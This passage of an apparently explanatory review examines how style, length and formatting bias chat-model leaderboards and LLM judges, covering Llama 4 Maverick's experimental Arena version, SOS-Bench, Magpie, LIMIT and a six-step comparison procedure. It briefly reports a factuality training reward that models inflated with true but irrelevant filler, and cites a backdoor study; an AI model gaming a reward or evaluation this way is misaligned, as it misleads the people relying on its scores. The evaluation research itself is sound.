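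With the full set of corrections, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The falls can't be attributed to tone alone, because the ranking used for comparison wasn't corrected for length or formatting either.

### The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted the model with an Arena rating of 1417, but attributed that rating to "an experimental chat version". Three days later, Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which the Arena's operators called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta should have made this clearer.

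heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta, when asked by reporters, said the version was optimised for chat and was one of several it was testing. The Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the name on the leaderboard included "Experimental". Both sides therefore agree that the highly rated model was not the one people could download, but neither statement explains how Meta trained it differently.

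The operators also released more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reports that when the Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

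A developer can clearly gain many places by tuning a model for voters. How much of this gain came from style is less certain, because tuning for conversation may also have made the answers more helpful. The experimental version was still in the top ten after the controversy, according to the example results for LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, which use votes released in July 2025 and no style control.

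The operators changed their policy after the episode. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limit the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

A second leaderboard found similar preferences among different voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to show two answers, one from the user's current model and one from another. The application hides the models' names until the user chooses. Most requests were everyday ones, with coding making up 12.4 percent and reasoning 4.0 percent.

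An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Scale AI also uses the Bradley–Terry model, with corrections for length, the number of Markdown elements and loading time. It measures length by the raw difference in tokens, so an extra 200 tokens count the same whether the other answer has 100 or 2,000.

| Model | No correction | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
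|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell most when the regression corrected for length. The ranks in the third and fifth columns show that corrections can offset one another. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without Markdown. Correcting for that alone lifted it from ninth to fifth, but applying all three corrections put it back in ninth.

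Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that something else could explain the link. One possible explanation is that models that reason before answering are slower but give better answers. In Scale AI's data, the thinking versions of Claude beat the standard versions on difficult requests. If the reasoning made their answers better, correcting for loading time removes some real quality along with any bias.

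### Style control as the default

Style control was optional at first. A copy of the Arena leaderboard from April 2025 on Hugging Face puts the uncorrected rank in the first column and the style-controlled rank in the second. *RSI Arena* reports that style control became the default in May 2025, and the Arena's own records are consistent with that. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects on search than on ordinary chat. This exception suggests that style control was already the default for chat.

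Readers can still see rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks in the ranking history that Arena published in April 2026.

The current coefficients are harder to establish because the changelog, which runs to October 2026, lists none for style. It also has no entry for a change to the list of style features or for the sentiment control that Chen and colleagues planned to add to every category. The values from 2024 and 2025 may therefore not be the ones used in today's ratings.

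The changelog does record two other corrections, both from May 2026. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through, and found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Perhaps users like a conversation to continue in the same style, though a company's models may also be better at continuing one another's work.

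### Is style part of quality?

Good layout and tone can make an answer more useful. Numbered steps help someone installing software more than a dense paragraph does, and someone asking about a frightening diagnosis may need kindness as well as correct facts. A voter who prefers such answers isn't making a mistake. LMArena itself lists helpfulness, tone and formatting among the components of human preference. If style counts as part of quality, the uncorrected rating is fairer than the corrected one.

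But style is also easy to change. A user can ask for bullet points or a shorter answer, but can't fix a gap in a model's knowledge that way. One added instruction might have won o3 some of the votes it lost for plain text. Style can also mislead people who can't check the content, as it did the crowd workers who rated imitation models in 2023. As with AlpacaEval's two win rates, the uncorrected rating suits someone choosing a chat model to use as it comes, and the corrected one suits someone who wants to know whether a student model learned anything beyond its teacher's style.

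The corrected rating is still only an approximation because, as with AlpacaEval's correction, the data are observational and longer answers may also be better. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and better.

A little algebra shows what happens in that case. Suppose that the log-odds of winning depend on extra length $z$ with a true effect $\gamma$, and on extra worked reasoning $r$ with an effect $\rho$. Suppose also that $r$ rises with length, on average by $\lambda$ for each unit of $z$. A regression that includes length but not reasoning will then estimate a length coefficient of roughly

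$$\hat{\gamma} \approx \gamma + \rho\lambda$$

With invented values of $\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 0.25, close to the Arena's figure, but 60 percent of it would reflect the value of the reasoning. Style control would remove the full 0.25, so a model that explains its steps would lose credit for doing so.

If a model is equally good on every request, the model strengths $\beta$ capture that quality and it doesn't affect the length coefficient. But the length coefficient can still pick up differences in quality between a model's own answers when the longer ones are also better.

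The correction can also be too weak. Its four original features don't include confident wording or flattery, for instance, so any votes gained through them still raise a model's style-controlled rating. Adding more features would help, but some might measure substance, as length already does to some extent.

LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and Markdown, which would address the problem more directly. Soumik's small comparison with human raters suggests that these trials might show only a mild preference for Markdown itself.

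Correcting for style cannot show whether an answer is true, or make up for the unequal access to Arena data that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that votes may not reflect factual errors, because checking claims by hand is slow. It added an optional ranking that combines human preference with the correctness of the claims in each model's answers.

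## Tests with checkable answers

Checkable tests don't depend on the tastes of voters or judges, but they cover only part of what people want from a chat model. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, collected human ratings of answers to everyday requests, such as making the sentence "I need you to stop parking in my space" friendlier. The quality of that answer depends on tone and clarity, which can't be checked against an answer key.

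### How answer format distorts the marks

A program that compares written answers with a reference can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. This probably happened to the imitation models of 2023 on Natural Questions.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, shows how large this error can be. Before fine-tuning, strict matching and an LLM judge gave a small Qwen3 model nearly the same scores on three benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the strict scores fell by 5 to 40 points on several benchmarks, while the judge's scores stayed stable. Most of the apparent loss of ability came from a change in how the model formatted its answers. Using an LLM to judge whether an answer is right is easier to defend than using it to pick the better of two answers, because it leaves less room for stylistic preference.

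The markers around the user's and the assistant's turns also affect scores. Feuer and colleagues tested a Mistral-7B model, fine-tuned on the synthetic conversations in UltraChat, with three sets of markers. Its average on LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark with definite answers, was 14.1, 11.8 or 3.8 depending on the set. That range is wider than most score differences between training datasets. Feuer and colleagues also warn that many exact-match benchmarks handle the markers incorrectly.

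Padding can even raise a score built from verified facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran a training method whose reward is mainly

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims in an answer. If $T$ is the total number of claims, as the formula suggests, an answer with one claim, correctly supported, earns 0.5 and an answer with nine earns 0.9. Irrelevant but true filler therefore raised the reward. On short factual questions, accuracy rose only from 3.4 to 5.2 percent, and on TruthfulQA it dropped sharply. A second LLM marker gave somewhat different absolute scores but confirmed the drop.

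### SOS-Bench and the correlations between benchmarks

By 2024, many researchers had stopped reporting checkable scores. In a list of methods compiled by Feuer and colleagues, seven of the ten from 2024 relied only on LLM judges, compared with one of the eight from 2023. Their alternative, SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style"), combines 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 items in total. It gives three separate scores:

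- **World knowledge** has 22,550 items, including MMLU-Pro, graduate-level science questions, and maths and programming problems.
- **Instruction following** has 740 items, from IFEval and part of LiveBench.
- **Safety** has 129,090 items, on matters such as social bias, toxic text and resistance to harmful requests.

The total overstates the breadth of the testing, because 85 percent of the items concern safety and a single test of social bias supplies 58,500 of them. The published margins of error match a calculation that pools all items in a category, so the largest tests presumably count most toward each category's score. Instruction following has so few items that its margin is about 3.6 points, compared with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.3 for safety.

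The three scores stand for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The first is a loose measure of honesty, since a model can have the relevant knowledge and still mislead. One safety test also rewards ignorance, because a model scores higher when it fails questions about hazardous subjects.

Feuer and colleagues compared published results for eight leading models to see whether judged and checkable benchmarks rank them similarly. HELM, from Stanford, is a broad collection of tests with definite answers.

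| Pair of benchmarks | Types | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Both checkable | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and the Arena | LLM judge and human votes | 0.81 |
| HELM and the Arena | Checkable and human votes | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and the Arena | Checkable and human votes | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | Checkable and LLM judge | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | Checkable and LLM judge | 0.40 |

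Benchmarks correlate most strongly with others of the same type. Human votes also seem to track results on checkable tests more closely than the LLM judge's scores do, which would make the judge a poor substitute for human voters in this respect.

These correlations are imprecise, though, because they come from only eight models. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.42 to 0.86 for the lowest correlation and from 0.24 to 0.96 for Arena-Hard with the Arena, so the two correlations could be equal. Choosing only top models also tends to lower correlations. The table suggests a gap but doesn't establish how large it is.

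In another test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's mostly technical requests with questions from internet forums such as AskHistorians. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the judge's scores depend little on the subject. A judge that mainly rewards style would produce this result, but the ranking would also hardly change if the better models were better at everything.

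### Magpie

The gap is easier to see when the base model stays the same and only the fine-tuning data change. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated fine-tuning data by giving Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only the marker that opens a user's turn. Because these models continue text, they produced plausible user requests, which the researchers then had them answer. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote the Magpie-Air dataset, and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote Magpie-Pro. Each had 300,000 conversations after filtering.

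Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on these and other open datasets. They also tested Meta's chat version of the same base model.

| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU (%) | Grade-school maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 8.3 | 3.6 | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| Magpie-Air | 22.7 | 14.9 | 64.5 | 52.2 |
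| Magpie-Pro | 25.1 | 18.9 | 64.3 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 22.9 | 20.6 | 67.8 | 71.7 |

The Magpie students roughly matched Meta's model when the judge scored them, but were about 20 points behind it in maths. Meta's model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had gone through preference optimisation and, by Xu and colleagues' account, been trained on more than 10 million examples. It was also Magpie-Air's teacher, so that student roughly matched its teacher's win rate without matching its ability to solve maths problems.

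Xu and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and attribute it to the small share of reasoning tasks in the data. When they added 150,000 examples of maths, code and reasoning to Magpie-Pro, the maths score rose from 47.9 to 63.1. Llama-3-8B could evidently learn more maths, but the weakness had not shown in the AlpacaEval results.

They report both kinds of score for ten filtered or publicly available datasets, which is enough to calculate correlations. The length-controlled win rate has a correlation of −0.39 with MMLU and 0.09 with grade-school maths, but with only ten points, neither differs reliably from zero. The MMLU scores all lie within three points of one another, while the highest win rate is three times the lowest, so fine-tuning changed what the judge rewarded far more than it changed knowledge.

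Magpie's results on SOS-Bench are similar. Feuer and colleagues compared three datasets on Llama-3-8B, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 60,000 pairs of answers.

| Training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu mix, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
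| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Before DPO, the Magpie model scored lower than the Tülu model on all three of SOS-Bench's checkable measures, by 7 points on instruction following and safety, but its Arena-Hard score was four times as high. Anyone choosing between the two datasets by the judge's scores would have picked Magpie.

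### How an 8B model came to outrank GPT-4

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score. Its safety score rose by 5 points, but its gain in instruction following was within the margin of error and its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. Feuer and colleagues report that the judge ranked this small model above GPT-4, and they attribute the result to its "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" answers. The same model lost almost all of its score when they made its answers sarcastic.

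The Magpie paper doesn't specify which version of GPT-4 it means. It is very unlikely to be the early version that Arena-Hard uses as its reference under the standard settings, because that version scores 50 by construction and the Magpie model scored 40.8. The claim must refer to another version or to the modified judging instructions used in some of the paper's experiments.

Xu and colleagues give a clearer example. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Magpie-Pro and then with DPO, and it won 53.5 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. Correcting for length lowered the figure to 50.1 percent, which still put the model level with one of the strongest of its time. On Arena-Hard, it scored only 35.7 percent against the older GPT-4.

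A reward model chose this model's training pairs by picking the best and worst of five answers to each request. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often favour bold text and lists, so some of the remaining advantage could come from formatting, which AlpacaEval's correction does not adjust for. The model may also have become more helpful with everyday requests, which these checkable tests barely measure.

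The pattern extends beyond DPO. Feuer and colleagues applied five preference-optimisation methods to the UltraChat model. All five raised its Arena-Hard score, from 4.4 to between 10.6 and 15.7, but none improved all three checkable scores. ORPO slightly raised knowledge and instruction following but lowered safety by almost 5 points. The starting score of 4.4 conflicts with the 9.2 they report elsewhere for what appears to be the same model, so the exact size of these gains is doubtful.

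### LIMIT

LIMA's 1,000 curated examples were the best-known argument that a small dataset is enough. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, put this to both kinds of test. They fine-tuned MPT-30B, an open base model, on LIMA and on Instruct-v3, a collection of 56,200 examples that includes many reading-comprehension exercises. They then ran 34 standard benchmarks in five categories. Their scores subtract what guessing would achieve. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the accuracy expected by chance, the score is

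$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

so 30 percent correct on questions with four options counts as only 6.7 percent. The table gives the results on this scale, in percent.

| Training data | World knowledge | Common sense | Language | Symbolic problems | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 48.4 | 42.9 |
| LIMA | 51.0 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 24.6 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
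| Instruct-v3 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 50.5 | 23.6 | 60.2 | 46.1 |
| 1,000 random examples from Instruct-v3 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 24.1 | 58.2 | 46.6 |
| LIMA and the 1,000 random examples | 49.5 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 25.1 | 51.2 | 45.2 |

GPT-4 ranked the models in the opposite order. On 300 open-ended requests, it preferred the LIMA model to the Instruct-v3 model 60.7 percent of the time, and to the model trained on 1,000 random examples 79.5 percent of the time. The requests came from LIMA's test set, which could have favoured the LIMA model, but GPT-4 also preferred it on requests from Instruct-v3. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA model wrote more and used more bullet points. They didn't measure length, so they couldn't say how much of the preference length explained.

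Instruct-v3's whole advantage in the benchmark averages comes from reading comprehension, and without that category the LIMA model would lead by about a point. Format probably accounts for some of the difference, since the benchmark counts some answers as correct only if they begin with the reference answer. Practice must matter too, since the Instruct-v3 model got 83.9 percent right on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the LIMA model got 75.3 percent. The two kinds of evaluation do disagree in this experiment, but it doesn't show that LIMA left the model less knowledgeable in general.

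### Amount and variety of training data

In *LIMIT*, training on 1,000 random examples gave benchmark scores as good as training on all 56,200. Feuer and colleagues, by contrast, found that across the datasets they tested, size predicted the checkable scores better than the selection method did, most strongly for instruction following. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't fit the pattern. The trend was similar but weaker with Mistral-7B as the base model.

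Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Feuer and colleagues trained their own Llama models for two passes over the data or 10,000 steps, whichever came first, so models with small datasets got far less training. Jha and colleagues allowed up to ten passes and kept the version that did best on the benchmarks, which came after the sixth pass for the 1,000 examples and after the second for the full set. *LIMIT* also used mostly tests with short or multiple-choice answers, while SOS-Bench includes tasks such as IFEval, where the model has to write a full reply under several constraints. A small dataset may be enough for tests with short answers but not for those that require full replies.

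Larger datasets don't always do better, even on SOS-Bench. Of the three datasets in the comparison with DPO, Magpie was the largest at 450,000 examples, but UltraChat, with 200,000, clearly beat it on instruction following and safety.

For variety, Feuer and colleagues compared general datasets with ones that specialise in a single skill:

| Training data | Examples | Programming | Maths | Language tasks |
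|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (general) | 3,000,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Bagel (general) | 4,000,000 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 39.2 |
| Numina-CoT (maths) | 860,000 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 29.2 |
| MetaMath (maths) | 400,000 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| Replete Coder (code) | 2,830,000 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 35.4 |
| Code Llama 3 (code) | 800,000 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 27.1 |

The general datasets came first in every column, even in the subjects that the specialist datasets cover. But they are also the largest, and both involved preference optimisation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. In maths, Numina-CoT matched Llama 3 Instruct within the margin of error, with less than a third of the examples.

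Some of the other figures look odd. Among the models trained on specialised data, the one trained on MetaMath, a maths dataset, scored highest in programming, yet it scored lowest of all the models in maths. The programming scores have margins of error of up to 7 points, and a mismatch in answer format could explain the maths result. Scores also vary between training runs, and three models that different teams trained on the same Tülu data scored between 9.9 and 18.3 on LiveBench's maths questions. Feuer and colleagues make a good case that general data are a safer choice than specialised data, but a weaker case that variety is the reason.

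### Do the two kinds of score still diverge?

The strongest evidence against a gap comes from Schaeffer and colleagues. They had 2,104 people compare the answers of four Llama 2 chat models with those of GPT-3.5, on more than 13,000 single requests and longer conversations, and correlated these ratings with 160 standard benchmarks. Most of the correlations were strongly positive, so they called cheap benchmarks surprisingly reliable predictors of human preference. But ratings for open questions and for help with language, such as the parking request, were unrelated to most benchmarks, and ratings on safety and adversarial requests tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

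Four models are too few to support much of this. With four points, two unrelated scores have about a one-in-four chance of a correlation beyond 0.75 in either direction. The choice of models matters even more. All four came from one family with similar training and differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models have more knowledge and also write better answers, so both scores rise together. The Magpie comparison instead kept the base model fixed and changed the training answers. The two results are compatible if judged scores depend on both ability and style, and track whichever varies more among the models compared. Open chat models often share a base model and differ in their fine-tuning data, as in the Magpie comparison.

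Feuer and Hegde provide a newer test of that situation with six students of different teachers, all trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Their results give a correlation of −0.41 between length-controlled win rate and MMLU-Pro, almost the same as the MMLU figure in the Magpie comparison. The correlation between win rate and IFEval is 0.52. Six students are too few to establish either correlation, and their MMLU-Pro scores differ by only four points. At most, judged scores may reflect instruction following somewhat better than they reflect knowledge.

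These results date from January 2025, and the teachers were 2024 models. Judges have improved since then, which may have narrowed the gap, but none of these correlations covers open models from 2026.

A model can also do well on both kinds of test. In *LIMIT*, adding LIMA to the 1,000 random examples kept most of the benchmark gain, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model almost as often as the one trained on LIMA alone. Feuer and Hegde combined about 247,000 conversations answered by Qwen2.5-72B with 100,000 exam questions and 20,000 algebra problems. The model trained on this mix had a higher average over nine benchmarks, some judged and some checkable, than one trained on Ai2's Tülu 3 data, which has about two and a half times as many examples. The exam questions came from MMLU's own auxiliary training set, so part of the gain on knowledge tests may come from familiarity with that style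 of question.

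## Comparing open chat models in practice

When AlpacaEval's developers corrected its leaderboard for answer length, many proprietary models rose and several high-ranking open models fell. Dubois and colleagues list the changes for the leaderboard of 19 March 2024. The table shows ten of the systems, with their mean answer lengths in characters.

| Model | Weights | Mean length | Raw win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) | Places gained or lost |
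|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Closed | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | Closed | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| Claude 2 | Closed | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | Open | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | Open | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | Open | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
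| PairRM with Yi-34B-Chat | Open | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | Open | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |
| OASST-SFT-Pythia-12B | Open | 726 | 1.8 | 3.3 | +3 |

The three systems that fell eight places all wrote longer answers on average than the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 2,049 characters. Their developers had all used PairRM, a small model that ranks answers. Dubois and colleagues note that developers of open models had an incentive to target AlpacaEval, and say the falls are consistent with those models having exploited its length bias.

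The models may instead have learned to write long answers from their training data, without being tuned for the benchmark. Guanaco-13B, which fell furthest in the table, fits this explanation better. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA on Open Assistant's human-written conversations, without preference optimisation, and released it at about the same time as AlpacaEval appeared, so they can hardly have tuned it for the benchmark. Its score dropped by only half a point, but this moved it a long way down because many models in that part of the ranking had similar scores.

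But long training answers don't always produce a wordy model. OASST-SFT-Pythia-12B also learned from Open Assistant conversations, yet it wrote less than half as much as Guanaco-13B and rose three places. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested the effect of length directly by shortening training answers to match a deliberately terse dataset. Three models trained on the shortened answers wrote a median of 1,300 to 1,314 characters, within 12 characters of models trained on answers in a neutral style.

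Preference optimisation can lengthen or shorten a model's answers. It made answers from Ai2's Tülu 2 models about 40 percent longer. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened one model's answers from 1,254 to 921 tokens, while the model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 9.9 to 38.5 percent.

The leaderboard therefore can't show whether a developer exploited the bias, picked a reward model that favoured length, or trained on a dataset of long answers. Measuring answer length before and after each training stage would at least show which stage added the extra length.

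### Contextual's model against Qwen's

The correction reversed the order of two open-weight models in the table. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO, a form of preference optimisation that uses answers individually marked as good or bad. It led Qwen1.5-72B-Chat by 33.2 to 26.5 percent on raw win rate, but trailed it by 29.7 to 36.6 percent after the correction.

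The raw rates indicate that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, preferred Contextual's answers to the reference answers more often than it preferred Qwen's. They don't compare the two models directly or explain the judge's choices. Contextual's answers were 63 percent longer than Qwen's, so length is a plausible explanation, but they could also have been more helpful.

The corrected rates suggest that Qwen would do better than Contextual if both models wrote as much as the reference model. The size of the gap is less certain, because the regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model. Qwen's answers were on average 500 characters shorter than the reference answers and Contextual's were 472 longer, but the correction raised Qwen's win rate by 10.1 points and lowered Contextual's by only 3.5.

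A rough calculation shows how much depends on this difference. On the log-odds scale, where a win rate $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, Contextual's rate moved by 0.163, or 0.173 for every 500 characters. Applying the same effect to Qwen gives

$$\ln\frac{0.265}{0.735} + 0.173 \approx -0.85$$

which is a win rate of about 30 percent, almost level with Contextual's 29.7. The correction thus gives good reason to doubt Contextual's lead, but Qwen's seven-point lead depends on a larger length effect in its own answers. That effect could partly reflect quality, if Qwen wrote more on the requests it handled best.

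The best way to settle the matter would be a blind comparison by human raters. Both models would answer the same everyday requests, once at any length and once within a fixed word range, and the raters would check for errors before choosing the better answer. If Contextual won only when length was unrestricted, its advantage would come from length itself or from material that needs the extra space. The raters' notes on what the longer answers added would help to show which. Tests of knowledge and maths would measure the models' ability in those subjects, but not the quality of their advice.

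Even a clear result would reveal little about the quality of the training data, because the two models have different base models and one is ten times the size of the other.

### Training on Arena data

A model can also gain an advantage by training on requests like those in the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measures this effect. The study was led by researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, for the same number of steps, and varied only the share of examples from Arena contests. The other examples came from Cohere's mix of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard requests with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

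| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 112 percent, while the MMLU score fell slightly. In slides for a talk on the study, Singh, Nan and colleagues add that the models trained on Arena data also beat the one trained without it.

In its reply, Arena correctly objected that the experiment used a fixed set of requests and an LLM judge instead of human votes, so it could not support a claim of a 112 percent gain on the Arena itself. The researchers cite a 98.6 percent correlation between Arena-Hard and the Arena's ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. Arena's reply did not include a comparable experiment with human voters either, so the size of the effect on votes is unknown.

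The MMLU result is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests often barely change after chat training, even when a model becomes more useful in conversation. Open-ended requests from another source would have better tested whether the improvement carried over.

Adaptation to a test differs from a length or style artefact because a model trained on many Arena puzzles may really be better at puzzles. Its score would then mislead only people who want to use it for other work. Arena users repeat some requests, and 7.3 percent of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Their interests are also uneven. In one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

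An artefact, by contrast, should raise scores on almost any judged test, whatever the subject. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because Arena examples differ from Cohere's own in their requests and probably also in the style of their answers. The results also don't include answer lengths or style-corrected win rates.

A follow-up could have a single teacher answer both the Arena requests and the other set of training requests at similar lengths. If the gain disappeared, it probably came from the style or quality of the original answers. If it remained on Arena-Hard but not on requests from elsewhere, adaptation would be the better explanation.

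### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticises the Arena for letting companies test many private versions of a model and publish only one. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. If $N$ versions are equally good and each rating has random error $\sigma$, the highest rating will exceed the true value by roughly

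$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

With 3,000 votes per version, $\sigma$ is about 6.3 rating points, so the best of 50 versions would gain about 18 points by luck. The formula somewhat overestimates the gain for 50 versions, and Arena puts it at about 11 points. Arena also points out that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

If the versions differ in how much voters like them, part of the gain is permanent. With a spread of 20 points between versions, the formula gives an increase of more than 50 points. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if votes mainly reflect usefulness, but a company whose versions differ mostly in tone and layout would be selecting for style, perhaps unintentionally. Style control would remove only the part of the advantage that comes from features it measures.

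Willison criticised the Arena's first replies on social media for not addressing this incentive to test many versions and publish the highest-scoring one. In a longer reply, the Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company behind the model had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Ratings of older open models may also be out of date. By the researchers' count, the Arena had officially or effectively retired 87.8 percent of open-weight models by April 2025, compared with 80 percent of proprietary ones. A retired model's rating is based on the requests users made while it was active, and the mix of requests has changed. The share in languages other than English grew from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. An open model that is good at Russian or Korean could therefore be rated too low if it was retired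 before requests in those languages became common.

### A procedure for comparing open models

The experiments with datasets, judges and corrections suggest six steps for a fair comparison.

1. **Use the same base model when comparing datasets.** In *OpenDataArena*'s general tests, datasets that did well on one base model tended to do worse on another. It also helps to test the starting model and the teacher. The developers of *OpenResearcher* (2026), an open project for training search agents, ran both with the same browser tools as their own model.

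2. **Publish mean answer lengths and counts of headings, bold passages and lists.** Readers can then check a developer's claims. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports that its method's answers are no longer than those of rival methods. But its own figures for one starting model give an average of 1,157 tokens, longer than seven of the eleven rivals. The runner-up, SimPO, scored 2.7 points lower with 796 tokens. Formatting counts matter separately, because two of Feuer and Hegde's students wrote similar amounts but differed greatly in their use of bold text and headings.

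3. **Give raw and corrected scores side by side.** In *RSI Arena*, people voted in 2026 between NVIDIA's own chat model and models that AI systems had trained. Without style control, NVIDIA's model led the one trained by OpenAI's Astra by 1,134 to 1,041, a gap that implies about 63 percent of the wins. With style control, it trailed by 1,054 to 1,061, effectively a tie. In a later round between the two, it won 39 of 65 contests and lost 18. The corrected ratings alone would hide this clear preference, and the raw ones alone would hide that style might explain it.

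4. **Use at least two judges, neither related to the teacher.** In Li and colleagues' experiments, a teacher used as a judge often favoured its own student. Even when judges agree on a ranking, they may disagree on the margins. Dubois and colleagues found the same order of five models with three judges, but Mistral Large's lead over the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 7.7 with Claude 3 Opus. The judging method matters too. Soumik had judges score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters by 11.5 points to 69.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0 percent at about a fifteenth of the cost. Agreement with people can't reveal a bias that people share, so the other steps are still necessary.

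5. **Add checkable tests of the skills the model is supposed to have.** AlpacaEval did not reveal the Magpie students' weakness in maths, for example. A broad collection such as SOS-Bench can catch gaps of this kind.

6. **State who wrote and selected the training answers, and where the requests came from.** Without the teacher's name, nobody can choose an unrelated judge. If the requests came from the Arena, readers also need to know that before interpreting an Arena-Hard score.

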